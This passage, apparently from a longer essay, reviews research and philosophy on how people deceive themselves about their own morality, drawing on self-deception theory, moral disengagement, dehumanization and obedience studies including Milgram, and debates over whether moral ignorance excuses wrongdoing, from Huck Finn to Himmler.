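These experiments raise the question of whether people want to look good to others or to themselves. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people want to look good to themselves because it helps them look good to others. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that if animals gain by deceiving each other, natural selection will favour those that can spot deception, and will then favour deceivers who are unaware of their own motives, because they will not give themselves away.

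Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). A conscious liar has to keep both the truth and the lie in mind, and may look nervous or seem stiff from trying to hide it. A person who believes their own story avoids these problems. If the truth comes out, people will also usually blame them less for a sincere mistake than they would for a lie. On this account, someone who ignored Batson's coin and felt fair about it would find it easier to convince others that they had been fair.

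One objection to Trivers and von Hippel's account of self-deception is that false beliefs harm the people who hold them. A man who wrongly thinks he is generous may be baffled when his friends stop inviting him. Trivers and von Hippel can reply that self-deception only has to benefit people on average, and that they may confine it to matters where being wrong does them little harm.

Critics also point out that people are poor at detecting lies. In experiments, they judge correctly whether a stranger is lying about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If ordinary liars are so rarely caught, a defence as elaborate as self-deception would help them little, and natural selection would be unlikely to favour it. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that these experiments mostly involve trivial lies between strangers, with no chance to ask questions, whereas our ancestors would have lied to people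 who knew them well, about things that mattered. That is plausible, but it is hard to check how often those lies succeeded.

Self-deception also raises a puzzle about what happens to the truth. If people lose track of it completely, they can no longer act on it, but if they keep it somewhere in mind, they could still reveal it by accident. This is less of a problem when people avoid learning the truth in the first place. Someone who does not click the button in Dana's game has nothing to hide and can honestly say they did not know. But a philosopher who thinks self-deception requires believing something while also knowing it is false would not call this self-deception.

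A simpler explanation is that people think well of themselves because it feels good. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, compared this explanation with Trivers's account in two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants did a difficult mental task. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately, these people were more overconfident about their performance than the rest. The pleasure of feeling clever cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups could enjoy it equally. The researchers also raised some people's confidence with imprecise feedback, and those people became more persuasive.

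This is good evidence that people sometimes come to believe what they need others to believe, but it only concerns beliefs about ability. Moral beliefs may be easier to distort, because people who overrate their test performance can look up their score but have no similar way to check how kind they are.

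## How people do serious harm while believing they are right

Keeping an extra dollar or misreporting a die roll is much easier to forget than torturing a prisoner or killing a neighbour. Yet people who have tortured or killed often still think they are good, and men in prison for violence can rate themselves kinder than other people. Researchers have two main explanations. Albert Bandura thought that people who do grave harm switch off their moral standards. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think that people often do such harm because they believe it is morally required.

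### Switching the standards off

Bandura thought that people normally hold back from doing wrong because they expect to feel guilty. But they feel guilty only if they see an act as breaking their own standards, so they can avoid the guilt by describing the act differently. He called this moral disengagement and listed eight ways of doing it. A guard who has beaten a prisoner, for example, could use all eight.

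| Mechanism | What the guard might think |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | The beating will make him talk, and that will save lives. |
| Euphemism | I softened him up. |
| Flattering comparison | His side does far worse to our men. |
| Displaced responsibility | The captain ordered it. |
| Shared responsibility | Everyone on the shift took a turn. |
| Playing down the effects | He'll be fine in a week. |
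| Dehumanization | He's an animal. |
| Blaming the victim | He brought it on himself. |

The guard can still believe that beating people is wrong. According to *Longitudinal Links of Individual and Collective Morality with Adolescents' Peer Aggression*, strategies like these let people keep seeing themselves as moral.

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* cites a meta-analysis of 20 articles on crime and another of 41 papers on aggression. Both found an average correlation of 0.35 with moral disengagement. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Disengagement and Cyberbullying* (Zhao and Yu, 2021) found a correlation of 0.34 for online bullying across 38 studies with 38,425 people. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 means that about 61% of people who are above the median on disengagement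 are also above the median on aggression. The equivalent figure for moral identity and good behaviour was 57%.

These correlations don't show that disengagement comes first, since a boy who has already hit someone has a reason to start believing that hitting is harmless. Answers to the questionnaires can also be ambiguous. Bandura's scale for children includes the statement that it is all right to fight to protect your friends. A girl who agrees may be making excuses, or she may sincerely believe that loyalty requires her to fight. Her answer raises her disengagement score either way, so we would expect the same correlation if Fiske and Rai were right.

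### Standards that demand harm

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Fiske and Rai argue that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it think they are putting a relationship right. They describe four motives. *Unity* means protecting the group from threats and contamination, *hierarchy* means respecting rank and punishing disobedience, *equality* means paying people back in kind, and *proportionality* means giving people what they deserve. A father who beats his son for answering back may believe that a good father has to, and would feel guilty if he didn't.

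Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) draw much of their evidence in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* from history and ethnography. They mention police who abuse suspects, gangs who defend their territory, suicide bombers, and brothers who kill a sister to cleanse the family's honour. They write that all of these people see their violence as justified or even virtuous. They also cite sociologists who have studied crime as a way of punishing people for perceived wrongs.

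The way perpetrators treat their victims also suggests that they see them as having human minds. Some humiliate their victims, hold show trials, or explain why the victims deserve to suffer, which would be pointless if they thought the victims could not understand. People also direct blame at those who can plan their actions and control themselves, and American courts give lighter sentences to children and people with mental disabilities. If violence is often punishment, we would therefore expect perpetrators to want victims with fully human minds.

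This evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. A suicide bomber gives up too much for greed to be a likely motive. But a brother who kills his sister may be afraid of what his uncles will do if he refuses, and a torturer may humiliate a prisoner because he enjoys it. Fiske and Rai also define morality very broadly. If any urge to put a relationship right counts as moral, then a jealous husband who beats his wife has a moral motive, and calling it moral explains less than it seems to.

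### Telling the two explanations apart

Bandura's explanation overlaps most with Fiske and Rai's in his account of moral justification. Suppose a militiaman says he killed his neighbours to save his country. On Bandura's account, he had some other motive, such as wanting their land, and the thought of saving the country quieted his conscience. On Fiske and Rai's account, he killed them because he thought he had to save the country. If someone had convinced him beforehand that his neighbours were harmless, he would still have wanted their land on Bandura's account, but he would have had no reason to kill them on Fiske and Rai's.

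Researchers cannot run that experiment, but they can compare the explanations by testing whether dehumanization makes it easier to harm someone. If people have to suspend their morals before they can harm anyone, seeing the victim as less than human should help, whatever the motive. If the harm is meant as punishment, dehumanizing the victim should not help, and might even take away its point.

Rai and colleagues tested this in five online experiments with Americans. They measured dehumanization by asking how capable the victims were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating. In the first experiment, people who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals (r = −0.39). Approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers showed no such link (r = −0.01). Since these practices differ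 in many ways, the second experiment asked only about drone strikes. People who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that killed civilians (r = −0.34), but people who saw less of a mind in ISIS terrorists did not approve more of strikes that killed terrorists (r = 0.11).

The third experiment asked 363 people how willing they would be to break a stranger's thumb in secret. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was John, aged 29, "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure". When the reward was $2 million, people were more willing to hurt the undescribed man (an average of 4.64 on a scale from 1 to 7) than John (3.90). When the motive was to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution, the description made almost no difference (4.04 without it and 4.13 with it). Rai and colleagues predicted this pattern, but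 the test of whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086).

In the last two experiments, people imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin. Those who imagined doing it for $10 saw less of a mind in him than people who imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46 out of 5), but those who imagined punishing an evil stranger did not see less of a mind in him. When the evil stranger was asleep, people who imagined punishing him saw more of a mind in him than people who didn't (3.60 against 2.98), as if they needed someone who could understand the punishment. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one replication of the study, from 2024, which succeeded.

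Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization on Support for Intergroup Violence*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They combined 120 samples, totaling 128,022 people, and found that dehumanization had a correlation of 0.35 with support for violence. Dislike had a correlation of just 0.16 and predicted almost nothing once the researchers controlled for dehumanization. This counts against some critics' view that people who call their enemies animals are only expressing hatred, but most of the studies measured dislike only as a lack of warmth, which is a poor test of hatred.

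Landry and colleagues questioned 3,773 people in places with violent conflicts or strong hostility, measuring dehumanization along with anger, disgust, contempt and hatred. Russians and Ukrainians judged each other during their war, as did Israelis and Palestinians in November 2023 and Hindus and Muslims in India. Americans judged Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles. In all seven samples, people who dehumanized the other group more were more willing to support extreme violence, such as war crimes or killing the whole group, even after the researchers controlled for dislike.

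When 1,180 people who had rated the other group well below fully human were asked whether they meant it, 59% said they really did believe the group was less than human in some sense. The rest said they were expressing something else. Those who meant the rating literally scored 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for violence than equally hostile people who didn't.

Landry and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from using "dehumanization" to mean two different things. Rai and colleagues asked about victims' mental abilities, while Landry and colleagues asked people outright how human the group was. A man could think that terrorists plan and suffer like anyone else but are too depraved to count as fully human. Dehumanizing them would then be partly a moral judgement, and it could give him a reason to kill them as well as make the killing easier. Landry and colleagues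 accept that both processes may operate.

The evidence therefore counts against the idea that people must stop seeing a mind in their victims before harming them. Neither group directly tested Bandura's other mechanisms, so we can conclude little about those from this evidence. Both groups also measured what people approved of or imagined doing, and many people who approve of executions could not carry one out.

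### Moral conviction

If moral standards can demand harm, people who feel strongly about right and wrong may be more willing to accept it. Linda Skitka and other psychologists have studied this by asking people how much their view on an issue, such as abortion or immigration, reflects their core moral beliefs. They call a view that reflects those beliefs a moral conviction. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews the results. People tend to treat their moral convictions as facts (r = 0.50 across 21 issues) that hold everywhere (r = 0.44).

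People who moralize an issue are also less tolerant of anyone who disagrees with them about it. In experiments, they sat farther away from someone with a different view. They also bargained more aggressively with opponents in economic games adapted to represent political compromises. In another study, participants were more likely to steal a pen the experimenters had lent them after reading about a legal decision that went against their convictions.

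In one study, half the participants learned that the state had executed a criminal defendant after a fair trial, and half that vigilantes had killed him before the trial. Participants who were convinced that he was guilty and had to be punished thought his death was equally fair either way. Whether he got a trial mattered only to those who were unsure of his guilt. Skitka and colleagues conclude from this and other research that people tolerate almost any means, including lying and violence, of achieving what they think is morally right.

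Moral conviction also has large benefits. In a meta-analysis covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases, people with stronger convictions were more likely to vote and campaign, equally so on the left and the right. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger convictions about the crisis did more to help refugees, by working in shelters, collecting donations and giving money. Conviction also helps people resist pressure. They keep their view when a majority disagrees, even in public, and they judge a court's ruling more by whether it seems right than by their earlier respect for the court.

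In *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, the summary of a talk, Skitka calls these findings both reassuring and terrifying. The same independence that lets one person refuse a cruel order can lead another to ignore a fair trial. The questions measure only how strongly people hold a view as a moral one, not whether the view is good, so a woman who shelters refugees and a man who wants to burn down the shelter could both get the highest score.

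### Why Milgram's volunteers continued

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the best-known evidence on whether people will harm others when an authority tells them to. A volunteer, called the teacher, tested another man, called the learner, on his memory of word pairs. The experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for each mistake, increasing it by 15 volts each time up to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In most versions he protested, then screamed, then fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave one of four set replies, ranging from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

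Milgram published these rates in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). Most versions had 40 participants, and a few had 20.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person gives the shocks while the teacher does a minor task | 92.5% |
| Standard version, with the learner in the next room | 65% |
| Same, with women as teachers | 65% |
| Shabby office in another town, with no mention of Yale | 47.5% |
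| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher must force the learner's hand onto a plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 20.5% |
| An apparently ordinary man gives the orders | 20% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0% |

When people could set the shock level themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum, so hardly any can have simply wanted to hurt the learner. Milgram proposed that people with an authority present enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. This is close to Bandura's displaced responsibility.

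FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* notes that the participants in Milgram's own recordings were far from emotionally detached. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* adds that Milgram had no independent evidence of a shift in responsibility, and that his theory cannot explain why some people in the same situation refused. The article reviews a book by the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar, who defends a version of the theory. She interviewed people who took part in the mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda, and she ordered volunteers to shock each other. Many in both groups said they were just following orders, though the volunteers had less to gain from saying so than the killers, who had an obvious interest in it.

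The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's participants continued because they believed in the research, which they call engaged followership. This explanation fits the rates in the table fairly well, since people should find it harder to identify with science when the learner is beside them, when the man giving orders isn't a scientist, or when the scientists disagree. But submission to authority can also explain most of these rates, because authority is weaker over the telephone or when two experimenters contradict each other.

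The experimenter's replies give a better test of whether people simply submit to orders. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to science, while "You have no other choice" is a plain order. When Jerry Burger partly repeated Milgram's study in the 2000s, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, every participant who heard the plain order refused to go on. People who simply submit to orders should have obeyed it. But the experimenter used it only after the other replies had failed, so only the most reluctant participants heard it.

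Burger's study is also a reason to be careful with individual rows of the table. FORRT reports that its participants obeyed equally often whether or not they saw someone else refuse, whereas obedience fell to 10% in Milgram's version with two rebels. Burger used only one rebel, which may explain the difference.

### What the participants said afterwards

Haslam and Reicher found support in the Yale archive, which holds participants' answers to a later questionnaire, according to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*. The Dish's *A Slightly Less Horrible Humanity* quotes a press report of the results. Of those who answered, 44% were "very glad" to have taken part, and 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all afterwards. One wrote, "I sure hope my efforts, and cooperation have been somewhat useful." In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues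 treat this happiness as what most needs explaining, and they attribute it to participants' belief that they had contributed to something worthwhile.

But by the time the participants answered, Milgram had told them the study's real purpose, and they knew that nobody had received a shock. Anyone who had felt very guilty might well have been delighted to learn this. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz therefore analysed interviews recorded immediately after the sessions. The British Psychological Society describes these as the participants' immediate, personal explanations, whereas the debriefing had influenced the later ones.

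In the interviews, few people mentioned a commitment to science, but many said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, accept this but argue that it fits their theory. They have a point, because people may trust an experimenter because they respect science, and may not think to mention something so obvious. Still, a theory that predicts enthusiasm for science gets only weak support from people who don't mention it. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, reply that people continued for several reasons, which seems likely given how differently the participants behaved.

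Some of Milgram's participants may not have believed that the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed that they were causing pain gave weaker shocks, on average, than people who didn't. If belief made no difference, this pattern would appear in 18 or more versions only about once in 200 times. Many of those who went to 450 volts may therefore have been less willing to hurt someone than they appeared. But people reported their beliefs afterwards, and those who had gone furthest had the most reason to claim that they had seen through the deception.

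Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* describes the newest analysis, in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to recordings of 136 sessions from four versies close to the standard one. Milgram had counted people as obedient if they kept giving shocks, but Kaposi and Sumeghy checked whether they also followed the rest of the memory test. According to Petrova's news article *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), the supposedly obedient participants broke the rules most of the time. This casts doubt on the view that people were trying to serve science, since a shock without a proper test has no scientific use. It also casts doubt on Milgram's view that they were obedient, since they were not doing what he had told them to do. However, nervous people make mistakes and rush unpleasant jobs, so the errors may show distress rather than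 a lack of interest in the research.

Gibson, in *Developing psychology's archival sensibilities*, warns researchers against treating the archive as a fully accurate record of what happened. Milgram did not ask his participants whether they saw the situation in moral terms. Skitka and colleagues argue that without knowing this, we cannot conclude that people gave up their moral beliefs to obey.

The participants' explanations do not fully fit either Bandura's account or Fiske and Rai's. Someone who gives shocks for the sake of science has a moral purpose, but does not think the learner deserves to suffer and would presumably prefer not to give the shocks. Trusting the experimenter to prevent real harm is closer to Bandura's idea of playing down the effects. For some participants, that trust may also have been reasonable, since universities do not normally let volunteers seriously injure each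 other.

### The same quarrel from both sides

People who have done harm may also remember it differently from the people they harmed. For *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman asked people to write about a time when someone had made them angry and a time when they had made someone else angry. Because the same people wrote from both sides, the differences between the two sets of stories cannot come from perpetrators being a different kind of person.

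When people had made someone angry, they usually described their own behaviour as understandable, but when they were the victims, they tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible. Victims also wrote about lasting damage and continuing grievances, while perpetrators treated the incident as over. The researchers suggest that a victim may put up with several provocations before losing their temper, and that the perpetrator notices only the last one and so thinks the victim is overreacting.

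These were mostly everyday quarrels, and people wrote about a different incident for each role. They may have chosen their own milder offences and other people's worse ones. In 1997, Stillwell and Baumeister avoided this problem by having everyone read the same story and retell it as if they were one of the characters. Those who took the perpetrator's part distorted it about as much as those who took the victim's. We should therefore not assume that only perpetrators deceive themselves. But someone who has done serious harm and sees it as a closed incident can keep a good opinion of himself while his victim is still suffering from it.

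### Harm without good intentions

Much of the harm people do has other causes. People rob and defraud others for money, often knowing that it is wrong. In Rai and colleagues' third experiment, people were about as willing, on average, to break a stranger's thumb for $2 million as to punish a man who recruited women into prostitution. Some people do harm because they enjoy cruelty, and others because they are afraid. Scott Straus, a political scientist, interviewed 210 men who had taken part in the Rwandan genocide, and many said they had joined in because other Hutu would have punished them for refusing.

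Indifference may cause more harm than hatred does. Someone who buys a shirt made in a sweatshop has nothing against the person who sewed it and may never think about her. Rai and colleagues suggest that the Nazis' comparison of Jews to rats may mainly have made the German public care less about what was happening to Jews, rather than making Nazi officials hate them more.

The reasons people give afterwards may also differ from their motives at the time. Straus interviewed prisoners, who had an incentive to say they were forced. A man who says he killed for his country may have believed that on the day, or he may have come to believe it later because he could not live with having killed for a neighbour's field. Letters and diaries written before the killing are better evidence than interviews years later, and so is what the killer gained or lost. If he took over the field, we have more reason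 to doubt that he killed for his country. He may have had both motives, and then even he may not know whether he would have killed without the prospect of the land.

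## Whether a sincere conscience should be followed, and whether it excuses

A man who kills his neighbours because he honestly believes he must is following his conscience. We usually advise people to follow their conscience, and we blame them less if they meant well. Philosophers and theologians have long asked whether we should do either in a case like his.

### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Jonathan Bennett (1974) compared three people with what he called bad moralities, meaning principles that he and his readers would deeply disapprove of. He wanted to see what happens when such principles conflict with sympathy, meaning any fellow feeling, such as pity. Sympathy is a feeling, not a judgement about what to do, and acting on it is sometimes wrong. A mother may pity her sick child as he clings to her in terror and still be right to hand him to the doctor.

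In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a boy from Missouri who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, an escaped slave. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He is shocked when Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he cannot buy them. Huck sets off in the canoe to report Jim, but feels sick when Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "He's white." He concludes that he was too weak to do the right thing.

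Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. His conscience gives him arguments about property and about what he owes Jim's owner, and he has only a feeling to set against them. It never occurs to him that slavery might be wrong.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps as head of the SS, also felt a conflict, but he resolved it the other way. He told SS generals that most of them knew what it was to see a thousand corpses lying together, and that having gone through with it and "remained decent fellows" was to their glory. He wanted his men to become neither heartless nor soft. When his doctor protested against the plan to destroy the Jews, Himmler admitted that they would suffer greatly and said that it would be a great burden for him. He had nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor attributed to inner conflict. Bennett concludes that Himmler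 had human sympathies and overrode them for the sake of a wicked morality.

Bennett may trust Himmler's speech too much. Praising killers for their decency also helps them go on killing, and Himmler may have been excusing himself when he talked of his burden. Any sympathy he had was also limited. In the same speech, he said that if 10,000 Russian women collapsed from exhaustion while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished.

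The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards killed nobody, but Bennett considers his morality worse than Himmler's. Edwards thought God was right to torture sinners for ever, because a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He added that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer and rejoice. Bennett suspects Edwards felt no conflict because he had little sympathy in the first place.

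After lying to the slave-hunters, Huck decides to give up on right and wrong and do whatever is handiest. Since he is kind, this will mostly turn out well. But Bennett thinks people need principles for times when they are angry, mean or depressed and their sympathies fail. Huck didn't see that he could keep principles and revise them in light of his sympathies. Bennett's example of someone who did is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and came to reject the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett also thinks people should not always follow their sympathies. In his view, the Allies were right to fight the Second World War, and someone horrified by particular incidents in it would have been right not to become a pacifist.

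### Acting better than one's own opinion

Bennett treats what moved Huck as a feeling without a reason behind it, but the philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck had a reason. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, she thinks Huck responds to the fact that Jim is a person, though he could not put this into words and might even deny it. That makes him praiseworthy, because the same fact makes helping Jim right. A boy who kept quiet only because confrontations upset him would deserve no praise for doing the same thing.

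Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience", which fits Arpaly's reading fairly well. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) records two objections to praising Huck. Paulina Sliwa argues that we praise people only for doing right intentionally, which Huck can't do because he doesn't know what is right. Michael Zimmerman goes further and says that Huck deserves blame, since he did what he believed was wrong. James Montmarquet also denies that Huck is praiseworthy, because Huck doesn't believe he ought to help. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects Montmarquet's claim and finds something in Huck's response that is common in everyday life.

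These philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves, but they can all accept that he acted better than he thought he did. This complicates premise 2, that people's conduct and self-reports are evidence of what they take to be good. Someone who only watched Huck might infer that he thought slavery was wrong, though he would have told them that helping Jim was theft. If Arpaly is right, this observer would be wrong about Huck's beliefs but would understand what he cared about better than someone who relied on his answer.

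### Aquinas on mistaken consciences

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asked whether a mistaken conscience binds, meaning whether disobeying it is wrong. Some theologians thought it bound people only in matters that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as picking up a leaf. Aquinas disagreed, because people can only choose an act as their reason presents it to them. Someone who does a good act believing it is wrong is therefore choosing it as something wrong. He compared this to a man who ignores a governor's order that he believes is the emperor's, and so shows contempt for the emperor. Aquinas applied the principle even to belief in Christ, which he thought necessary for salvation. He argued that a person whose reason presents that belief as bad does wrong by choosing it.

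On this view, Huck did wrong by protecting Jim, but he would not necessarily have done right by betraying him. Aquinas thought that a single defect makes an act bad. The people who killed the Apostles thought they were serving God, but they still did wrong.

Whether a mistaken conscience excuses someone depends on the mistake. Aquinas excused people who were not negligent in failing to know a circumstance, such as a man who sleeps with a woman he takes to be his wife. He did not excuse a man who thinks he has a duty to sleep with somebody else's wife, because that man is ignorant of God's law, which everyone is obliged to know.

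A person whose conscience is inexcusably mistaken therefore does wrong whether they obey it or not. Aquinas denied that this traps them, since they can correct the mistake. But Huck can't imagine any morality except the one he learned in Missouri, so he doesn't know there is anything to correct. Aquinas wrote elsewhere in the *Summa* that ignorant people sin only when they ought to be acquiring the knowledge they lack, and it is hard to say when that was for Huck.

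### The case for excusing moral ignorance

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think that ignorance of right and wrong can excuse people just as ignorance of circumstances does. Rosen's *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) begins with Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. If Ed ignored clear signs, he is to blame for not knowing where he was, and so for trespassing. If he watched for signs but missed them, he is to blame for neither. He could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but nobody expects walkers to do that.

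The full argument has four premises.

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if, and because, they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. People cannot simply decide what to believe, so they are to blame for their ignorance only if it came from something they did or failed to do earlier, and they are to blame for that.
3. To be directly to blame for anything, people must do it while consciously believing that it is wrong, all things considered.
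4. All this applies to ignorance about right and wrong as well as to ignorance about facts.

It follows that every blameworthy act either is a case of weakness of will or results from one. Suppose a surgeon forgets to check a chart and orders the wrong type of blood. By premise 1, she is to blame for the transfusion only if she is to blame for not knowing the patient's blood type. By premise 2, that depends on whether she is to blame for not checking. But she forgot, so she didn't know she was neglecting a duty, and we have to look for an earlier failure. If she knew that she was forgetful and that she ought to ask a colleague to remind her, but didn't ask, she is to blame. If we find no such failure, she is blameless.

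Rosen's main example of moral ignorance is a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves. Everyone in his society agreed that it was bad to be a slave, but nobody objected to slavery itself. Rosen thinks that only a moral genius could have seen that it was wrong, and that we can't blame the lord for not being one. He makes a similar case for an American father in 1952 who saved for his sons' education but not for his daughters'. Anyone who reasons well enough may be able to discover moral truths, but the same was true of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and we don't blame the mathematicians who missed it for centuries.

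Rosen then extends the argument to people who know that they are breaking a moral rule. In his example, a virus has rewired Bonnie's brain, and she has since examined the arguments for morality carefully and found them unconvincing. She steals a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children, knowing it is wrong but not much caring. Rosen treats her indifference as ignorance of how much other people matter. He suggests that the ordinary causes of bad character work much like the virus, in which case very few wrongdoers are to blame for anything.

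Premise 3 seems the weakest. A man planning an assault may think only about how to avoid being caught, but he still knows that assault is wrong, just as he knows his own address when he isn't thinking about it. Several philosophers hold that this kind of background belief is enough to make someone blameworthy. Alexander Guerrero argues that suspicion can be enough too, because people who think an act might be seriously wrong ought not to do it.

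### Harman and Moody-Adams

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, rejects premise 4. She begins with Anne, who puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she blamelessly believes it is sugar. Anne is not to blame for poisoning him. In a variant, Alice thinks the powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide and spoons it in anyway. She doesn't know it is cyanide either, but she is plainly to blame, so ignorance alone does not excuse.

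Rosen could answer that Anne's false belief excuses her, and that the slaveholder also has a false belief. Harman replies that Anne is blameless because nothing she knows counts against what she is doing. The slaveholder knows that he is enslaving someone, and Harman holds that this is enough to make him blameworthy, whatever he thinks of slavery.

She proposes that people have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions, and that they are often to blame for failing to, even if they thought carefully. Her examples include a businessman who worries about his ruthless practices, debates them with his brother, and sincerely concludes that they benefit the economy. Drawing on Arpaly's work, she suggests that such people are to blame because they care too little about what matters. If their upbringing made them that way, they are unlucky but still to blame.

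Harman offers this as an alternative to Rosen's view and does not claim to prove it. Her main support is the judgement that people like the businessman are to blame. Rosen would dispute this because he thinks it is unfair to blame people for missing something we could not reasonably have expected them to see. The two may partly be talking about different things, since Harman bases blame on how much the wrongdoer cared about the people affected rather than on whether the wrongdoer could fairly have been expected to do better.

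Michele Moody-Adams doubts that people like the Sumerian lord were unable to see the truth. *Culture and Responsibility*, Benson's reply to her, reports her argument that the evidence usually offered for such an inability may show only that people chose to be ignorant. Slaveholders, for example, live off other people's work, so they have good reason not to ask whether they should. She calls this affected ignorance and considers it "the main obstacle to moral progress in social practices" (quoted in *Willful Ignorance*, 2017).

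In experiments, many people decline to learn how their choices affect a stranger, even when only a few dollars are at stake. These people know there is something to find out, whereas a slaveholder may not notice that he is avoiding anything. Rosen could then apply premise 3 again and say that the slaveholder did not knowingly do wrong by failing to ask. But the slaveholding lord in Rosen's example knew that slavery was terrible for the slaves, and could have wondered what justified it.

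### Rush and Himmler

Benjamin Rush's mistake was about facts, so Aquinas would excuse him unless he was negligent. Rosen notes that we can fault experts who make grave decisions even for not knowing things that are very hard to know, so we can expect more of a physician than of a walker in the woods. James Lind's scurvy trial shows that a doctor could already think of testing a cure. But if the idea never occurred to Rush, he is not to blame under premise 3.

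For Harman, the question is whether Rush was more like Anne or Alice. He was cautious when he began bleeding patients, so at first he knew he was taking a risk. But Alice could have put down the spoon, whereas Rush's patients might have died without treatment. If he is to blame, it is probably for losing that caution so quickly. On Moody-Adams's account, he may have had a motive for avoiding the truth about his cure, since he enjoyed his success and had staked his reputation on it. But he took the cure himself when he fell ill, which he would hardly have done if he had been avoiding the truth about it.

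Himmler had false beliefs about race, but he knew that he was killing people, so his ignorance was mainly about what matters. Aquinas would not excuse him, because he thinks everyone is obliged to know that murder is wrong. Harman would not excuse him either. Rosen and Zimmerman's argument implies that he is blameless for millions of murders if he sincerely thought them right and never knowingly neglected to question that belief. Rosen could say that Himmler probably did neglect it at some point. Unlike the Sumerian lord, he had heard objections from his own doctor, and he told his generals that nobody would ever write the history of what they had done, which suggests that he knew how it would look. But then Himmler's guilt depends on whether he once pushed aside a doubt, and it seems much more certain that he was guilty than that he ever doubted. That is a good reason to reject one of their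 premises. Harman's verdict on him is more believable, though her view also requires her to blame people who had far less chance of knowing better.

### Keeping to rules

Views about blame are of little use to people who are still deciding what to do. They cannot pick out their own false moral beliefs, because they stop holding a belief once they see that it is false. But Bennett thinks they can be sure that some of their principles need changing. They have a further reason for doubt if they know that nearly everyone has a high opinion of their own morality, and that this opinion is a poor guide to how they behave. They may feel as certain as Anne, but they know that the feeling is weak evidence, which puts them closer to Alice. Guerrero's principle implies that they should hold back from anything that would be terrible if they were wrong.

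Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, argued in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would benefit everyone by taking power, because the belief benefited ancestors who held it. He concluded that anyone who thinks a murder or a fraud would serve the greater good should distrust the thought and keep to the rule against such acts. He accepted that killing one person could be right in principle if it were certain to save five, but denied that a human being could be that certain.

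Suppose, for example, that breaking a rule would be best in only one of 100 tempting situations. A man recognises that one, but also wrongly believes that he should break the rule in ten of the others. If he breaks it whenever that seems right, he will be wrong ten times out of eleven. He does better by always keeping it, unless the one good exception matters more than the ten bad ones together. People with better judgement would need the rule less, but most people think their judgement is better than his.

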